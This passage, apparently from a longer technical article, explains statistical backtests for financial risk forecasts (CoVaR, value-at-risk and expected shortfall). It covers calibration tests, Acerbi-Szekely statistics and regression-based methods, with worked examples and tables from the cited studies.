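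They translate the result into a traffic light for a bank's model. The light is green if the model's VaR forecasts are comparable to the benchmark's and its CoVaR forecasts are better, orange if its CoVaR forecasts are worse, and yellow if the data show no clear difference. If the bank's VaR forecasts are clearly worse (red) or clearly better (grey), the supervisor should repeat the comparison with the same VaR forecasts for both models, so that the difference in S2 depends only on CoVaR.

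Using the same VaR forecasts also increases power. In a simulation with 500 days, Fissler and Hoga compared correct CoVaR forecasts with ones that were on average 28.5% as large. A two-sided test detected the difference in 83.6% of cases when both sets came with the same VaR forecasts, and in 76.0% when the VaR forecasts were different but equally good. These rates are modest for such a large error. They also overstate the test's power, because the VaR forecasts were far too low as well, so about a third of all days counted as distress instead of 5%.

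### German stocks when the US market is in distress

Fissler and Hoga applied the method to daily losses from 2000 to 2020, with the S&P 500 as X, the German DAX 30 index as Y and both levels at 0.95. The benchmark combined a standard GARCH volatility model for each index with a Gaussian *copula*, a function that links the two loss distributions. The alternative used a GARCH variant in which losses and gains can affect volatility differently, and a t-copula, which makes joint extremes more likely. Fissler and Hoga re-estimated the parameters of both models daily from the last 1,000 days, which left 4,193 forecasts to evaluate.

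| | Benchmark | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Distress days (about 210 expected) | 213 | 218 |
| Joint hits | 15 | 16 |
| Share of distress days without a joint hit (95% expected) | 93.0% | 92.7% |

Both models have somewhat more joint hits than expected, which would be about 11, or 5% of the distress days. Given the number of distress days, a binomial test for too many joint hits has a p-value of 12% for the benchmark and 8% for the rival. The hit counts alone therefore reject neither model and slightly favour the benchmark.

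The rival scores better, with lower average values of both S1 and S2. The test rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value of 2.9%, or 3.0% when CoES is included, so the result falls in the green zone. The benchmark's joint hits also cluster more, for example at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in early 2020. The comparison doesn't show whether the t-copula is responsible for the difference, because the rival also uses a different volatility model.

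### Less than one joint hit a year

The evidence comes from a little over 200 distress days in more than 16 years of forecasts. Fissler and Hoga conclude that the one-year period in the Basel rules is far too short for CoVaR. With both levels at 0.95, 250 days contain on average 12.5 distress days and 250 × 0.0025 = 0.625 joint hits. Even if the CoVaR forecasts are correct, 53% of years have no joint hit. With both levels at 0.99, correct forecasts lead to an average of one joint hit in 40 years.

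Suppose a bank's VaR forecasts for the market are correct, but its CoVaR forecasts are so low that its losses exceed them on 10% of distress days instead of 5%. A test that rejects after three or more joint hits in a year has a size of 2.5% and a power of only 13% against this error. With ten years of data, a test that rejects after 12 or more joint hits has a similar size and a power of about 59%.

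Fissler and Hoga suggest using longer records or a looser definition of distress, such as β = 0.9, which doubles the number of distress days but means the forecast describes a milder crisis. Zhong and Hou estimate CoVaR at levels so high that the data contain few or no events that extreme, by extrapolating from less extreme losses. This helps forecasters, but a tester checking the estimates against later outcomes still has to wait for joint hits.

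Another option is to test the forecast probability that two losses exceed their own VaRs on the same day. *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies* (2026) compares the number of such days between 2020 and 2025 with the sum of the forecast probabilities. At the 1% level, the counts for all eight copula-based models were within their 95% predictive intervals, although some conditional checks showed discrepancies. Two benchmarks that combine GARCH with changing correlations predicted too few joint exceedances. The copula-based models' passes are weak evidence, because even six full years of daily data would contain only about 22 exceedances for each currency, and joint exceedances cannot be more frequent.

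## Turning the zero-expectation conditions into a calibration test

Nolde and Ziegel turn the zero-expectation conditions into a *conditional calibration test*, a general test of whether an average is too far from zero to be due to chance. It requires little more than an identification function, so the same calculation works for VaR, for VaR with ES, and for CoVaR with the VaR of the other loss.

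### The calculation

1. For each day t, compute V_t from that day's forecasts and loss.
2. Multiply V_t by one or more test functions h_t, which the tester must know the evening before. The product z_t = h_t V_t has q entries, one for each condition under test. In the simplest case h_t is 1 and z_t is just V_t.
3. Average z_t over all n days. Call the result z̄.
4. Estimate the covariance matrix Ω of z_t by averaging the products z_t z_t′, where the prime turns a column into a row.
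5. Compute T = n z̄′ Ω⁻¹ z̄ and reject the forecasts if T exceeds the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom.

The chi-squared distribution describes the sum of q squared independent standard normal variables. Its 95% quantile is 3.84 for q = 1, 5.99 for q = 2 and 9.49 for q = 4. Statisticians call T a Wald statistic. With a single condition it reduces to

T = (Σ z_t)² / Σ z_t².

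Step 4 ignores any correlation between different days, although financial losses are far from independent. Conditional calibration is what allows this. Take two days s and t, with s the earlier one. On the evening before day t, both z_s and h_t are already fixed numbers, so

E[z_t z_s′ | past] = h_t E[V_t | past] z_s′ = 0.

The terms are therefore uncorrelated over time if the forecasts are right, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. As with the independence of hits, changing volatility does not affect the argument. The terms can be squared without first subtracting their average, because their mean is zero under the null hypothesis.

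For long records, T then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Nolde and Ziegel take this result from Giacomini and White, who proved it in 2006 for differences between the scores of two forecasters. The proof uses only the property just derived and some technical conditions, so it also applies to identification functions.

### Thirty-three hits in 1,000 days

Suppose a bank forecasts VaR at level 0.975 for 1,000 days and has 33 hits instead of the expected 25. V1 is 0.025 on each of the 967 days without a hit and −0.975 on each of the others. The values add up to −8.0 and their squares to 31.975, so

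T = 8.0² / 31.975 = 2.0.

This is well below 3.84, and the p-value is 16%. Kupiec's statistic for the same record is 2.4, which leads to the same decision.

The approximation is not symmetric, however. With 17 hits, the record is just as far from 25, but T is 3.82, just short of rejection. Each hit adds almost 1 to the sum of squares, so a record with more hits looks noisier and the same gap produces a smaller T. The test rejects at 16 hits or fewer, which a correct forecaster has with probability 3.6%, and at 37 or more, which has probability 1.4%. The total is the intended 5%, but most of these rejections come from records with too few hits, which make the bank look too cautious.

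Now add the ES forecast. To keep the arithmetic short, let the forecasts be the same every day, v = 1.960 and e = 2.338, the correct values for a standard normal loss. V2 is then −0.378 on a day without a hit, and a hit that exceeds VaR by x adds 40x. The statistic for the pair needs the two averages, a for V1 and b for V2, and three entries of Ω:

T = n (a² Ω22 − 2ab Ω12 + b² Ω11) / (Ω11 Ω22 − Ω12²).

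From the 33 hits, a = −0.008 and Ω11 = 0.032. The other moments depend on how large the hits were. The table compares two possible records:

| | Moderate hits | Large hits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean excess over VaR on the 33 hits | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared excess | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Average of V2 (b) | 0.216 | 0.678 |
| Average of V2 squared (Ω22) | 18.70 | 52.14 |
| Average of V1 × V2 (Ω12) | −0.576 | −1.027 |
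| T for V2 alone | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| T for the pair | 2.6 | 11.2 |

If the forecasts were correct, the mean excess would be 0.378. In the first record the mean excess of the hits is only slightly larger, and T is far below the cutoff of 5.99. In the second record T is above the cutoff, with a p-value of 0.4%, even though the statistic based on the hit count alone is still 2.0.

The two separate statistics in the first record, 2.0 and 2.5, add up to much more than the joint statistic. Each extra hit lowers the average of V1 and raises the average of V2, so the two components partly reflect the same evidence. Adding the separate statistics would count the eight surplus hits twice. The joint statistic corrects for this overlap through the entry Ω12.

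### When neighbouring days are correlated

The shortcut in step 4 fails if the tester only wants to know whether the forecasts are calibrated on average. In the market where each day is 90% likely to be of the same type as the day before, the hits of the forecaster who always announces 4.93 cluster. The variance of his average V1 is therefore about a fifth larger than step 4 assumes, and a test with a nominal size of 5% would reject him in about 7.4% of long records. These rejections are false alarms if the test is for calibration on average, although they would be a weak signal of a real error if it were for conditional calibration.

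Overlapping forecasts, such as daily forecasts of the ten-day loss, have correlated V values even when they are perfect.

In both cases the tester needs an estimator robust to autocorrelation, usually called HAC, for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent". It adds to Ω the weighted average products of z_t with its earlier values, up to a maximum lag L. The common Bartlett version gives lag j the weight 1 − j/(L + 1), so with L = 4 the weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The added terms make the estimate noisier.

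Nolde and Ziegel describe such a test of average calibration but do not run it, because they consider the conditional version more suitable for risk management. They also note that the theory for several components at once still had to be worked out.

### Choosing the test functions

Conditional calibration is equivalent to E[h_t V_t] = 0 for every function h_t of past information. A test uses only a few of these functions, and the choice of functions determines which errors it can detect.

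Suppose everyone knows the evening before whether a day will be turbulent, and let h_t be 1 on turbulent days and 0 on calm ones. The forecaster who always announces 4.93 has hits on 5% of turbulent days, so V1 averages −0.025 on them, and h_t V_t averages −0.0125 over all days. Its average square is 0.0241. After 1,000 days these expected values give

T = 1,000 × 0.0125² / 0.0241 = 6.5,

which is above 3.84. With h_t = 1 the expected average would be zero.

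Adding test functions does not always improve the test, because each one raises the cutoff, so rejection requires stronger evidence of any single error. Switching to another strict identification function for VaR and ES has the same effect as changing the test functions, because it only multiplies V by a matrix that depends on the forecasts.

### McNeil and Frey's exceedance residuals

One of the best-known tests of ES is nearly a special case. McNeil and Frey (2000) computed the *exceedance residual* (y − e)/σ only on days with a hit, where σ is the forecast standard deviation of that day's loss. If the forecasts are right, these residuals average to zero. They assumed that each loss equals a predictable mean plus σ times a random shock, and that the shocks are independent and identically distributed.

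Nolde and Ziegel obtain the same quantity from the pair (V1, V2). Their test function adds the components with weights that depend on the forecasts:

h_t V_t = (1/σ) × [ (e − v)/(1 − α) × V1 + V2 ].

On a day without a hit, V1 is 1 − α and V2 is v − e, so the bracket is zero. On a day with a hit, V1 is −α, and the bracket becomes

−α(e − v)/(1 − α) + (v − e) + (y − v)/(1 − α) = (y − e)/(1 − α).

The product is the exceedance residual divided by 1 − α on days with a hit, and zero on other days. McNeil and Frey divide the sum of the residuals by the number of hits, whereas the average in step 3 amounts to dividing it by n(1 − α). The two divisors are close when the hit rate is close to 1 − α, and such constants cancel in T anyway.

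This derivation needs weaker assumptions because the standard deviation σ is now only part of a test function. The test remains valid even if the distribution of the shocks changes over time, provided the forecaster fixed σ the evening before. A poor estimate of σ reduces the test's power but does not make correct forecasts fail in long records. Dividing by σ also keeps a few turbulent weeks from dominating the sum.

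For the two records above, with σ = 1, the residuals average 0.072 and 0.422, and T is 1.1 and 10.9. The second record again leads to rejection. But this version tests one condition instead of two, so errors can cancel. Suppose a bank with standard normal losses reports its VaR and ES at level 0.95, which are 1.645 and 2.063, as if they were the figures for 0.975. Its ES is 12% too low, but 2.063 is the mean loss beyond 1.645, so its exceedance residuals average to zero. The error shows up only in the hit rate, which is 5% instead of 2.5% and which the residuals do not measure.

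### One-sided tests and their signs

For VaR alone, a one-sided test works like the Basel hit count and rejects only if the average of V1 is too far below zero. In the record with 33 hits, the average divided by its standard error is −1.41, which gives a one-sided p-value of 7.9%. The exact binomial probability of 33 or more hits is about 7.0%. Test functions must not be negative in this test, since a negative value would turn evidence that forecasts are too low into evidence that they are too high.

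For VaR and ES together, the signs need more care. The expectation of V2 is g(v) − e, where g has its minimum, the true ES, at the true VaR. This gives four basic cases:

| Forecasts | Expectation of V1 | Expectation of V2 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR too low, ES correct | negative | positive |
| VaR too high, ES correct | positive | positive |
| VaR correct, ES too low | zero | positive |
| VaR correct, ES too high | zero | negative |

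Low forecasts lower the average of V1 and raise the average of V2, so a test for low forecasts should reject when the first average is far below zero or the second is far above it.

If V1 has a non-negative expectation and V2 a non-positive one, both forecasts are at least as high as the true values. The converse does not hold. For example, a cautious bank with standard normal losses might report its 99% VaR, 2.33, and the correct 97.5% ES, 2.34. Neither figure is too low, but V2 has an expectation of 0.12, so with enough data the test will reject the forecasts. A rejection through V2 can mean that ES is too low or that VaR is wrong in either direction.

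Nolde and Ziegel call forecasts *super-calibrated* if every component of the identification function has a non-negative expectation, and *sub-calibrated* if every component has a non-positive one. For VaR alone, super-calibrated forecasts are the cautious ones. For VaR and ES together, they test sub-calibration and describe this as testing whether both forecasts are at least as high as the optimal ones. That description is right for the ES component but wrong for the VaR component, where a non-positive expectation means that the forecast is no higher than the true VaR. As defined, the test counts too few hits against a bank, but not too many.

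This error seems to affect the published p-values as well as the wording. In an example with 250 days at level 0.975, where a correct forecaster expects 6.25 hits, several methods have a one-sided p-value of 0.091, which is the formula's result for three hits. Another reported value, 0.005, corresponds to two hits. Reversing the sign of V1 before the test fixes the problem.

A one-sided test of the pair produces two p-values, and rejecting whenever either is below 5% would raise the size to as much as 10%. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of p-values, so the smaller one has to be below 2.5%. Nolde and Ziegel prefer a rule by Hommel (1983), which is also valid however the components depend on each other. With q p-values and an overall size η, it rejects if, for some m, the m-th smallest is at most

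mη / (q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/q)).

For two p-values and η = 5%, Hommel's rule rejects if the smaller is at most 1.67% or the larger is at most 3.33%. Two p-values of 3% therefore lead to rejection under Hommel's rule but not under Bonferroni's. If one p-value is 2% and the other is above 3.33%, only Bonferroni's rule rejects.

With the signs corrected, the record with moderate hits has p-values of 7.9% for V1 and 5.7% for V2, and neither rule rejects. In the record with large hits, the p-value for V2 is 0.15%, and both rules reject.

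### Ten forecasters, 5,000 days

Nolde and Ziegel tried the tests on simulated losses from a known distribution. Volatility follows a GARCH model, each loss depends partly on the previous one, and the shocks have a skewed t distribution, with heavy tails and more weight on large losses. One forecaster knows all this and issues the optimal forecasts. Nine others re-estimate a model from the last 500 days. They use the right volatility equations but assume normal, t or skewed t shocks, and only the last assumption is correct.

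Within each group, one forecaster computes VaR and ES from the assumed distribution. The second uses the model's estimates of past shocks, a method called *filtered historical simulation*. The third fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest of these shocks, a method from *extreme value theory*.

The table gives two-sided p-values for VaR at 99% and for the pair (VaR, CVaR) at 97.5%. The simple tests use h_t = 1. The general test for VaR adds the VaR forecast as a second test function, and the general test for the pair uses McNeil and Frey's residuals.

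| Assumed shocks | Tail from | Hit rate at 99% | VaR, simple | VaR, general | Pair, simple | Pair, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | assumed distribution | 2.5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Normal | past shocks | 1.1% | 0.420 | 0.007 | 0.653 | 0.231 |
| Normal | extreme value theory | 1.0% | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.886 | 0.226 |
| t | assumed distribution | 1.8% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
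| t | past shocks | 1.1% | 0.679 | 0.029 | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| t | extreme value theory | 1.0% | 0.888 | 0.140 | 0.995 | 0.498 |
| Skewed t | assumed distribution | 0.9% | 0.454 | 0.221 | 0.695 | 0.419 |
| Skewed t | past shocks | 1.1% | 0.584 | 0.018 | 0.843 | 0.758 |
| Skewed t | extreme value theory | 0.9% | 0.554 | 0.270 | 0.962 | 0.564 |
| Optimal forecasts | known distribution | 0.9% | 0.364 | 0.576 | 0.131 | 0.571 |

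All four tests detected the two forecasters who used the wrong tail distribution. The normal model's average ES forecast was 33% below the optimal forecaster's, and the t model's was 37% above it.

The general test for VaR also rejected all three methods based on past shocks, which had passed the simple test with a hit rate of 1.1%. One of these methods assumed the correct distribution, so the rejection seems to reflect a weakness in estimating a 99% quantile from 500 past shocks. The general test rejected other models at lower levels. For VaR at 90%, the simple test rejected only the t model with its own tail, while the general test also rejected the normal model with its own tail and the two other methods with t-distributed shocks.

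For the pair, the general test rejected only one more case than the simple test, the t model with its own tail at level 0.754, where the simple test had a p-value of 0.086. The four methods that assume the wrong shocks but estimate the tail from data passed both tests at all three levels. Nolde and Ziegel suspect that the tests for the pair have less power than those for VaR, but they want more evidence before concluding this.

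All these p-values come from a single simulated record, so they illustrate the tests but don't measure how often each one detects a given error. They also don't rank the forecasters, since all seven fitted models that passed the simple test of the pair have higher p-values in it than the optimal forecasts.

### How past hits led to a false rejection

Nolde and Ziegel included earlier values of V1 among the test functions for VaR at 99%, much as Christoffersen's test and the dynamic quantile test use past hits to predict the next one. The two-sided test then rejected every forecaster, including the optimal one. They suggest that the statistic's distribution is very skewed and so approaches the chi-squared slowly. A referee pointed to unstable estimates of Ω⁻¹ as another possible cause.

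A short calculation shows how severe the skewness is. In 5,000 days, a correct forecaster has about 50 hits, but the expected number of times that two hits fall on consecutive days is only 0.5. With a probability of about 61% this never happens. The product of today's V1 and yesterday's is then −0.0099 on about 100 days and 0.0001 on the other 4,900. The products add up to −0.5 and their squares to 0.00985, so

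T = 0.5² / 0.00985 = 25.

The average is tiny, but the estimated variance is even smaller because the rare event that accounts for nearly all of the true variance did not occur. A single pair of consecutive hits would reduce T to about 0.3.

A joint statistic is at least as large as the statistic for any one of its conditions, so adding other test functions cannot fix this. A test that uses the last four values of V1 fails whenever any of the four lags lacks such a pair, which happens in about 98% of records of this length. A tester looking for clusters at the 99% level should therefore simulate the distribution of T under correct forecasts instead of using the chi-squared table.

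### One year of data

The same weakness affects even the simplest test when the record is short. If 250 days at the 99% level pass without a hit, V1 is 0.01 every day and the formula gives T = 250. This is an overwhelming rejection, although a correct forecaster has an 8.1% chance of a year without hits.

Nolde and Ziegel repeated their simulation with 1,000 records of 250 test days and examined one unusually calm record in detail. Eight of the ten methods, including the optimal forecaster, had no hit at the 99% level. The paper leaves the two-sided p-values for VaR blank for these methods because the estimated covariance matrix was singular. The normal model with its own tail, the worst in the long simulation, had two hits and passed with a p-value of 0.723.

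For the pair, the simple two-sided test rejected every method except that normal model. The one-sided test also rejected the optimal forecaster, with a p-value of 0.000. Given the sign of V1 in that test, this is consistent with a record of at most one hit at the 97.5% level. Correct forecasts produce so few hits in only 1.3% of years, so about 13 of the 1,000 records should look like this. Nolde and Ziegel picked the record for its strange results, so it shows what can go wrong in a single year but not how often.

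### Forty-five years of the NASDAQ

With real losses there is no optimal forecaster for comparison, but the record can be much longer. Nolde and Ziegel applied six of the methods to the NASDAQ Composite index from 1971 to 2016, giving 10,920 test days. For VaR, the second test in the table uses yesterday's V1 as an additional test function. The general test for the pair again uses exceedance residuals.

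| Assumed shocks | Tail from | Hit rate at 99% | VaR, simple | VaR, with yesterday's V1 | Pair, simple | Pair, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | assumed distribution | 2.3% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Normal | past shocks | 1.3% | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Normal | extreme value theory | 1.2% | 0.112 | 0.152 | 0.261 | 0.015 |
| Skewed t | assumed distribution | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.248 |
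| Skewed t | past shocks | 1.2% | 0.046 | 0.108 | 0.139 | 0.067 |
| Skewed t | extreme value theory | 1.1% | 0.181 | 0.290 | 0.327 | 0.117 |

Only the skewed t model with extreme value theory passed all four tests. The long record makes the tests sensitive to small errors, so a hit rate of about 1.2% instead of 1% can be enough for rejection. All six methods, including this one, failed for VaR when Nolde and Ziegel used the VaR forecast as a test function, as in the simulation. Either the volatility model does not suit these data, or the test function makes the test too strict for practical use, and the p-values do not show which.

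Nolde and Ziegel conclude that the simple tests may suffice in practice, since they often agree with the general ones on real data. For the pair, the table supports this only in part, because two of the six methods get opposite results from the two tests. The normal model with extreme value theory passes the simple test and fails the general one. The skewed t model with its own tail clearly fails the simple test but has acceptable residuals, perhaps because its hits are too frequent but about the right size on average. The general test for the pair replaces two conditions with one, so it is not a stricter version of the simple test, and running both is safer than running only one.

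### Mixtures of correlation estimates, 2011 to 2025

A more recent application, *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (He and Rachev, 2026), keeps both components of the pair and adds a test function to each. It forecasts VaR and ES at level 0.975 for four portfolios of exchange-traded funds on 3,772 days. In its main method, a machine-learning model chooses how to mix two estimates of the correlations between the funds, one that weights all past days equally and one that favours recent days.

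He and Rachev's calibration test has four conditions. The first two are V1, with its sign reversed, and V2 divided by the ES forecast. The other two multiply these quantities by the logarithm of the ES forecast, to check whether the errors differ between quiet and risky days. He and Rachev standardise this logarithm with its mean and standard deviation over the whole period, which were not known in advance. This does no harm, because the standardised conditions are fixed combinations of the original ones and give the same T. The covariance estimate is the Bartlett version with four lags. One-day forecasts do not need the lags under conditional calibration, but the lags also protect the test if the forecasts are calibrated only on average.

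For the portfolio of shares and bonds, the test rejected three of twelve methods at the 5% level: historical simulation (p = 0.045) and two models with normal shocks (p = 0.001 or less). The learned mixture passed with a p-value of 0.238, as did a half-and-half mixture with 0.262. The dynamic quantile test, which uses only hits, rejected six of the twelve.

A method that uses equally weighted correlations was among those that only the dynamic quantile test rejected. Losses exceeded its VaR on 3.13% of days. For this hit rate, the simple test with h_t = 1 gives T = 4.9, above the cutoff of 3.84, but the four-condition test has a p-value of 0.088. Adding three conditions that showed less error made the excess hits harder to detect.

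The learned mixture had these results in the four portfolios:

| Portfolio | Hit rate (2.5% expected) | Dynamic quantile test | Four-condition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds | 2.78% | 0.097 | 0.238 |
| With foreign shares and medium-term bonds | 2.78% | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| With corporate bonds as well | 2.68% | 0.641 | 0.035 |
| With smaller companies and real estate as well | 2.65% | 0.200 | 0.015 |

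The joint test rejects for the last two portfolios, even though their hits look unremarkable. This suggests that the problem lies in the ES forecasts or in errors that change with the level of risk. The evidence is not strong, because He and Rachev report these p-values without correcting for multiple testing. With four portfolios, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, and the smallest p-value, 0.015, is just above it.

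## Testing expected shortfall when the value-at-risk forecast is wrong or missing

When a joint test such as He and Rachev's rejects a set of forecasts, the p-value does not show whether VaR, ES or both were wrong. Testing VaR first and the size of the hits afterwards leaves a similar problem, because "it's tough to take a decision when one of the two parts fails", as the risk researcher Carlo Acerbi says in Sherif (2014), *Expected shortfall*.

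Sometimes the VaR forecast is missing. Dimitriadis and Bayer (2019), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, point out that supervisors receive ES forecasts, but not necessarily the VaR, volatility or tail forecasts that most ES tests also need. Banks must calculate the matching VaR for the Basel hit counts at 97.5%, but someone who has only the ES figures cannot compute V1 or V2.

### Three tests from 2014

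Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, proposed three tests at a time when many people believed that ES could not be backtested because it has no scoring function of its own. The first two tests compare losses with ES forecasts on days with a hit. For N hits in n days, the statistics are

Z1 = 1 − (1/N) × Σ y_t/e_t

Z2 = 1 − 1/(n(1 − α)) × Σ y_t/e_t,

where both sums run over the hits. Correct forecasts give both an expectation of zero, and negative values suggest that ES is too low.

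Z1 is McNeil and Frey's average residual with the sign reversed and e in place of σ. It assumes that VaR is correct and does not measure the number of hits. Z2 divides the plain second component, e − y · 1{y > v}/(1 − α), by e and averages the result, so it depends on both the number and the size of the hits. Suppose 250 days at level 0.975 have 11 hits instead of the expected 6.25, and the losses on those days equal the ES forecasts on average. Z1 is then 0, while Z2 is 1 − 11/6.25 = −0.76. Acerbi and Szekely designed Z2 to detect ES forecasts that are too low when the VaR forecasts are correct or also too low, but not when they are too high.

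The third statistic, Z3, requires a forecast of the whole distribution. The tester finds the rank of each loss within that day's forecast distribution. If the forecast distributions are right, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each day, the tester converts the full set of ranks back into losses using that day's distribution, averages the worst 2.5% and compares the average with its expected value. Z3 averages this comparison over all days.

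To get a p-value, the tester simulates many records from the forecast distributions and counts how often the statistic is lower than the observed one. The bank therefore has to store at least the forecast tail for every day. With Z2, a fixed cutoff can replace the simulation, because the 5% cutoff for 250 days is close to −0.7 for normal losses and for most t-distributed ones. Even for the very heavy tails of a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is only −0.82.

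The next table gives the power of the tests over 250 days, at a size of about 4%. Each row describes how the true losses differ from the forecast distribution, and the last column shows the Basel hit count at 99%.

| True losses | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 | Hit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same t distribution (5 degrees of freedom), but 22% larger | – | 51.8% | 25.2% | 37.4% |
| 5 degrees of freedom instead of 10 | – | 43.4% | 48.9% | 37.7% |
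| 3 instead of 10, same variance | – | 8.6% | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 instead of 10, same VaR at 97.5% | 72.7% | 28.8% | 62.8% | 24.9% |

Acerbi and Szekely conclude that their tests are generally more powerful than the hit count. In the third row, however, Z2 has very little power because the VaR forecast is also wrong. The ES forecast is too low (2.52, when the true value is 2.90), but the VaR forecast is too high (1.99, when the true value is 1.84), so fewer losses exceed it than expected. This shortage of hits almost exactly offsets the larger size of the losses, which leaves the expectation of Z2 at about −0.02.

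### The minimally biased test

Acerbi and Szekely (2017), in *General properties of backtestable statistics*, replaced Z2 with a statistic that reacts much less to VaR errors. In terms of losses, its value for a single day is

(1 − α)(e − v) − max(y − v, 0).

This is −(1 − α) times V2, so it is the second component of Nolde and Ziegel's pair with the sign reversed. In the third row of the table, V2 has an expectation of about 0.40, which correctly indicates that the ES forecast is too low.

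The new test is also less likely to reject a correct ES forecast when the VaR forecast is wrong. For a standard normal loss with the correct ES of 2.338 and a VaR forecast of 1.80 instead of 1.96, the expectation of Z2 is −0.35, halfway to the cutoff of −0.7, while that of the new statistic, V2, is only 0.033. Acerbi and Szekely therefore prefer the new test to Z2 in all circumstances.

The test is called a *ridge backtest* because a VaR error in either direction makes the ES forecast look too low, just as a step to either side of a mountain ridge leads down. The same mechanism explains why testers of variance forecasts can usually assume a mean of zero. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.05, this assumption raises the apparent variance only from 1 to 1.0025.

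The name "minimally biased" comes from a later article by Acerbi and Szekely, *The minimally biased backtest for ES*. They acknowledge that every ES backtest is unavoidably sensitive to VaR errors, and present theirs as the one that minimises this sensitivity. MathWorks' *Overview of Expected Shortfall Backtesting* recommends the test to users who have the forecast distributions.

### Whether this makes ES backtestable

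Acerbi and Szekely call a quantity *backtestable* if it has a function Z(forecast, outcome) whose expectation is zero only at the true value and strictly increases with the forecast. The first condition is strict identification. The second ensures that, of two forecasts that err in the same direction, the worse one gets a worse result.

Not every strict identification function meets the second condition. For a positive mean μ, the function (r − y)/r² has expectation (r − μ)/r². If μ is 10, the expectation is 0.025 for a forecast of 20 but only 0.009 for a forecast of 100, so it is closer to zero for the much worse forecast. Acerbi and Szekely show that r − y is the only suitable function for the mean, apart from a constant factor. For a quantile, the corresponding function is 1{y ≤ v} − α, on distributions without jumps or flat stretches.

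ES is not backtestable under this definition because it has no strict identification function of its own. Acerbi and Szekely agree with their critics on this, but argue that in practice a small VaR error has a negligible effect on the test, and that the effect always goes in the direction a cautious supervisor would prefer.

They add that V2 measures the size of an error, which a hit count cannot do. If the VaR forecast is correct, the expectation of V2 is ES − e, the amount by which the ES forecast falls short. A hit rate of 5% instead of 2.5% shows that the VaR forecast is too low, but the true VaR could be slightly higher or a thousand times as high, depending on the shape of the tail.

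Acerbi and Szekely say that this argument only helps a supervisor who wants to catch ES forecasts that are too low. They also claim that a VaR error can never make their test miss such a forecast. This is true of the expectation of V2, but in a single year the test can still miss one by chance.

A large VaR error can also lead to the rejection of a correct ES forecast. Acerbi and Szekely would accept this as a penalty, since a model with a badly wrong VaR gets ES right only by luck. But a cautious bank that reports its 99% VaR with the correct 97.5% ES would face the same penalty.

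Dimitriadis and Bayer define a backtest more narrowly, as a test that may use only the outcomes and the forecasts of the risk measure being tested. Under that definition, a test based on V2 is a test of VaR and ES together. According to Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *Extending the Application of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Calculating Market Risk*, He, Kou and Peng made a similar objection to the 2014 tests, which they called indirect. Moldenhauer and Pitera (2018), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, remark that "backtesting" has no uniform definition, so statements about whether ES can be backtested are subjective. The disagreement is mostly about words, since no one disputes that a test needs either a VaR forecast or an assumption that takes its place.

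### Doing without the VaR forecast

Moldenhauer and Pitera replace the VaR forecast with the assumption that the differences e_t − y_t, at least in the loss tail, are independent and follow the same distribution every day. Each difference is what remains of the bank's capital reserve after the day's loss. The tester adds the differences from worst to best and counts how many can be included while the total stays negative. If the worst six are −3, −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.2, the running totals are −3, −4, −3.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.7, so the count is five, or 2.0% of a 250-day record. Correct forecasts at level 0.975 should give about 2.5% in a long record, and a much higher share suggests that the ES forecasts are too low.

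Dimitriadis and Bayer use regression instead. They adapt a test that Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969 for forecasts of the mean, and model the true ES as a linear function of the forecast:

ES of Y_t given the past = γ1 + γ2 e_t.

Correct forecasts have an intercept γ1 of 0 and a slope γ2 of 1. A bank that always reports 80% of its true ES has a slope of 1.25. Another bank might react too little to volatility and report 3.51 on calm days and 5.85 on turbulent ones, when the true values are 2.34 and 7.01. Its forecasts are right on average, but the slope is 2 and the intercept is −4.68.

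Because ES has no scoring function of its own, the regression needs a second equation for VaR. Let v̂ and ê be the values that the two equations give for a day. The regression chooses the coefficients with the lowest average of

V2(v̂, ê, y)/ê + ln ê.

The derivative of this score with respect to ê is −V2/ê², and with respect to v̂ it is V1/((1 − α)ê). At the best coefficients, weighted averages of V1 and V2 are therefore zero. The tester then uses a Wald statistic to check only the coefficients of the ES equation. The three versions of the test differ in how they model VaR:

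| Version | Forecasts needed | VaR equation | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | VaR and ES | linear in the VaR forecast | γ1 = 0 and γ2 = 1 |
| Strict | ES | linear in the ES forecast | γ1 = 0 and γ2 = 1 |
| Intercept | ES | ES forecast plus a constant | γ1 = 0, with the slope fixed at 1 |

The auxiliary version is unaffected by some VaR errors. If a bank's VaR forecasts are always 10% too low, the VaR equation corrects them, and the correction is not part of what is tested. Only the intercept version allows a one-sided test, which rejects when γ1 is clearly positive, meaning that the ES forecasts are too low. In the other two versions, forecasts that are too low can move the intercept and the slope in various ways.

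### When the VaR equation is wrong

The strict version assumes that VaR is a linear function of the ES forecast. This holds if only volatility changes from day to day and the mean stays at zero. For normal losses, VaR is then 0.838 times ES. If the mean or the shape of the tail also changes, two days with the same ES can have different VaRs, and the linear function gives the wrong VaR for at least one of them.

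Any error in VaR raises the ES that V2 implies, so the estimated coefficients for correct ES forecasts converge to values that overstate ES somewhat, instead of to 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and Bayer call these limits the *pseudo-true* values, and they prove that the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution when it measures deviations from them. But the tester doesn't know the pseudo-true values and has to measure deviations from 0 and 1, so with enough data the test can reject correct ES forecasts.

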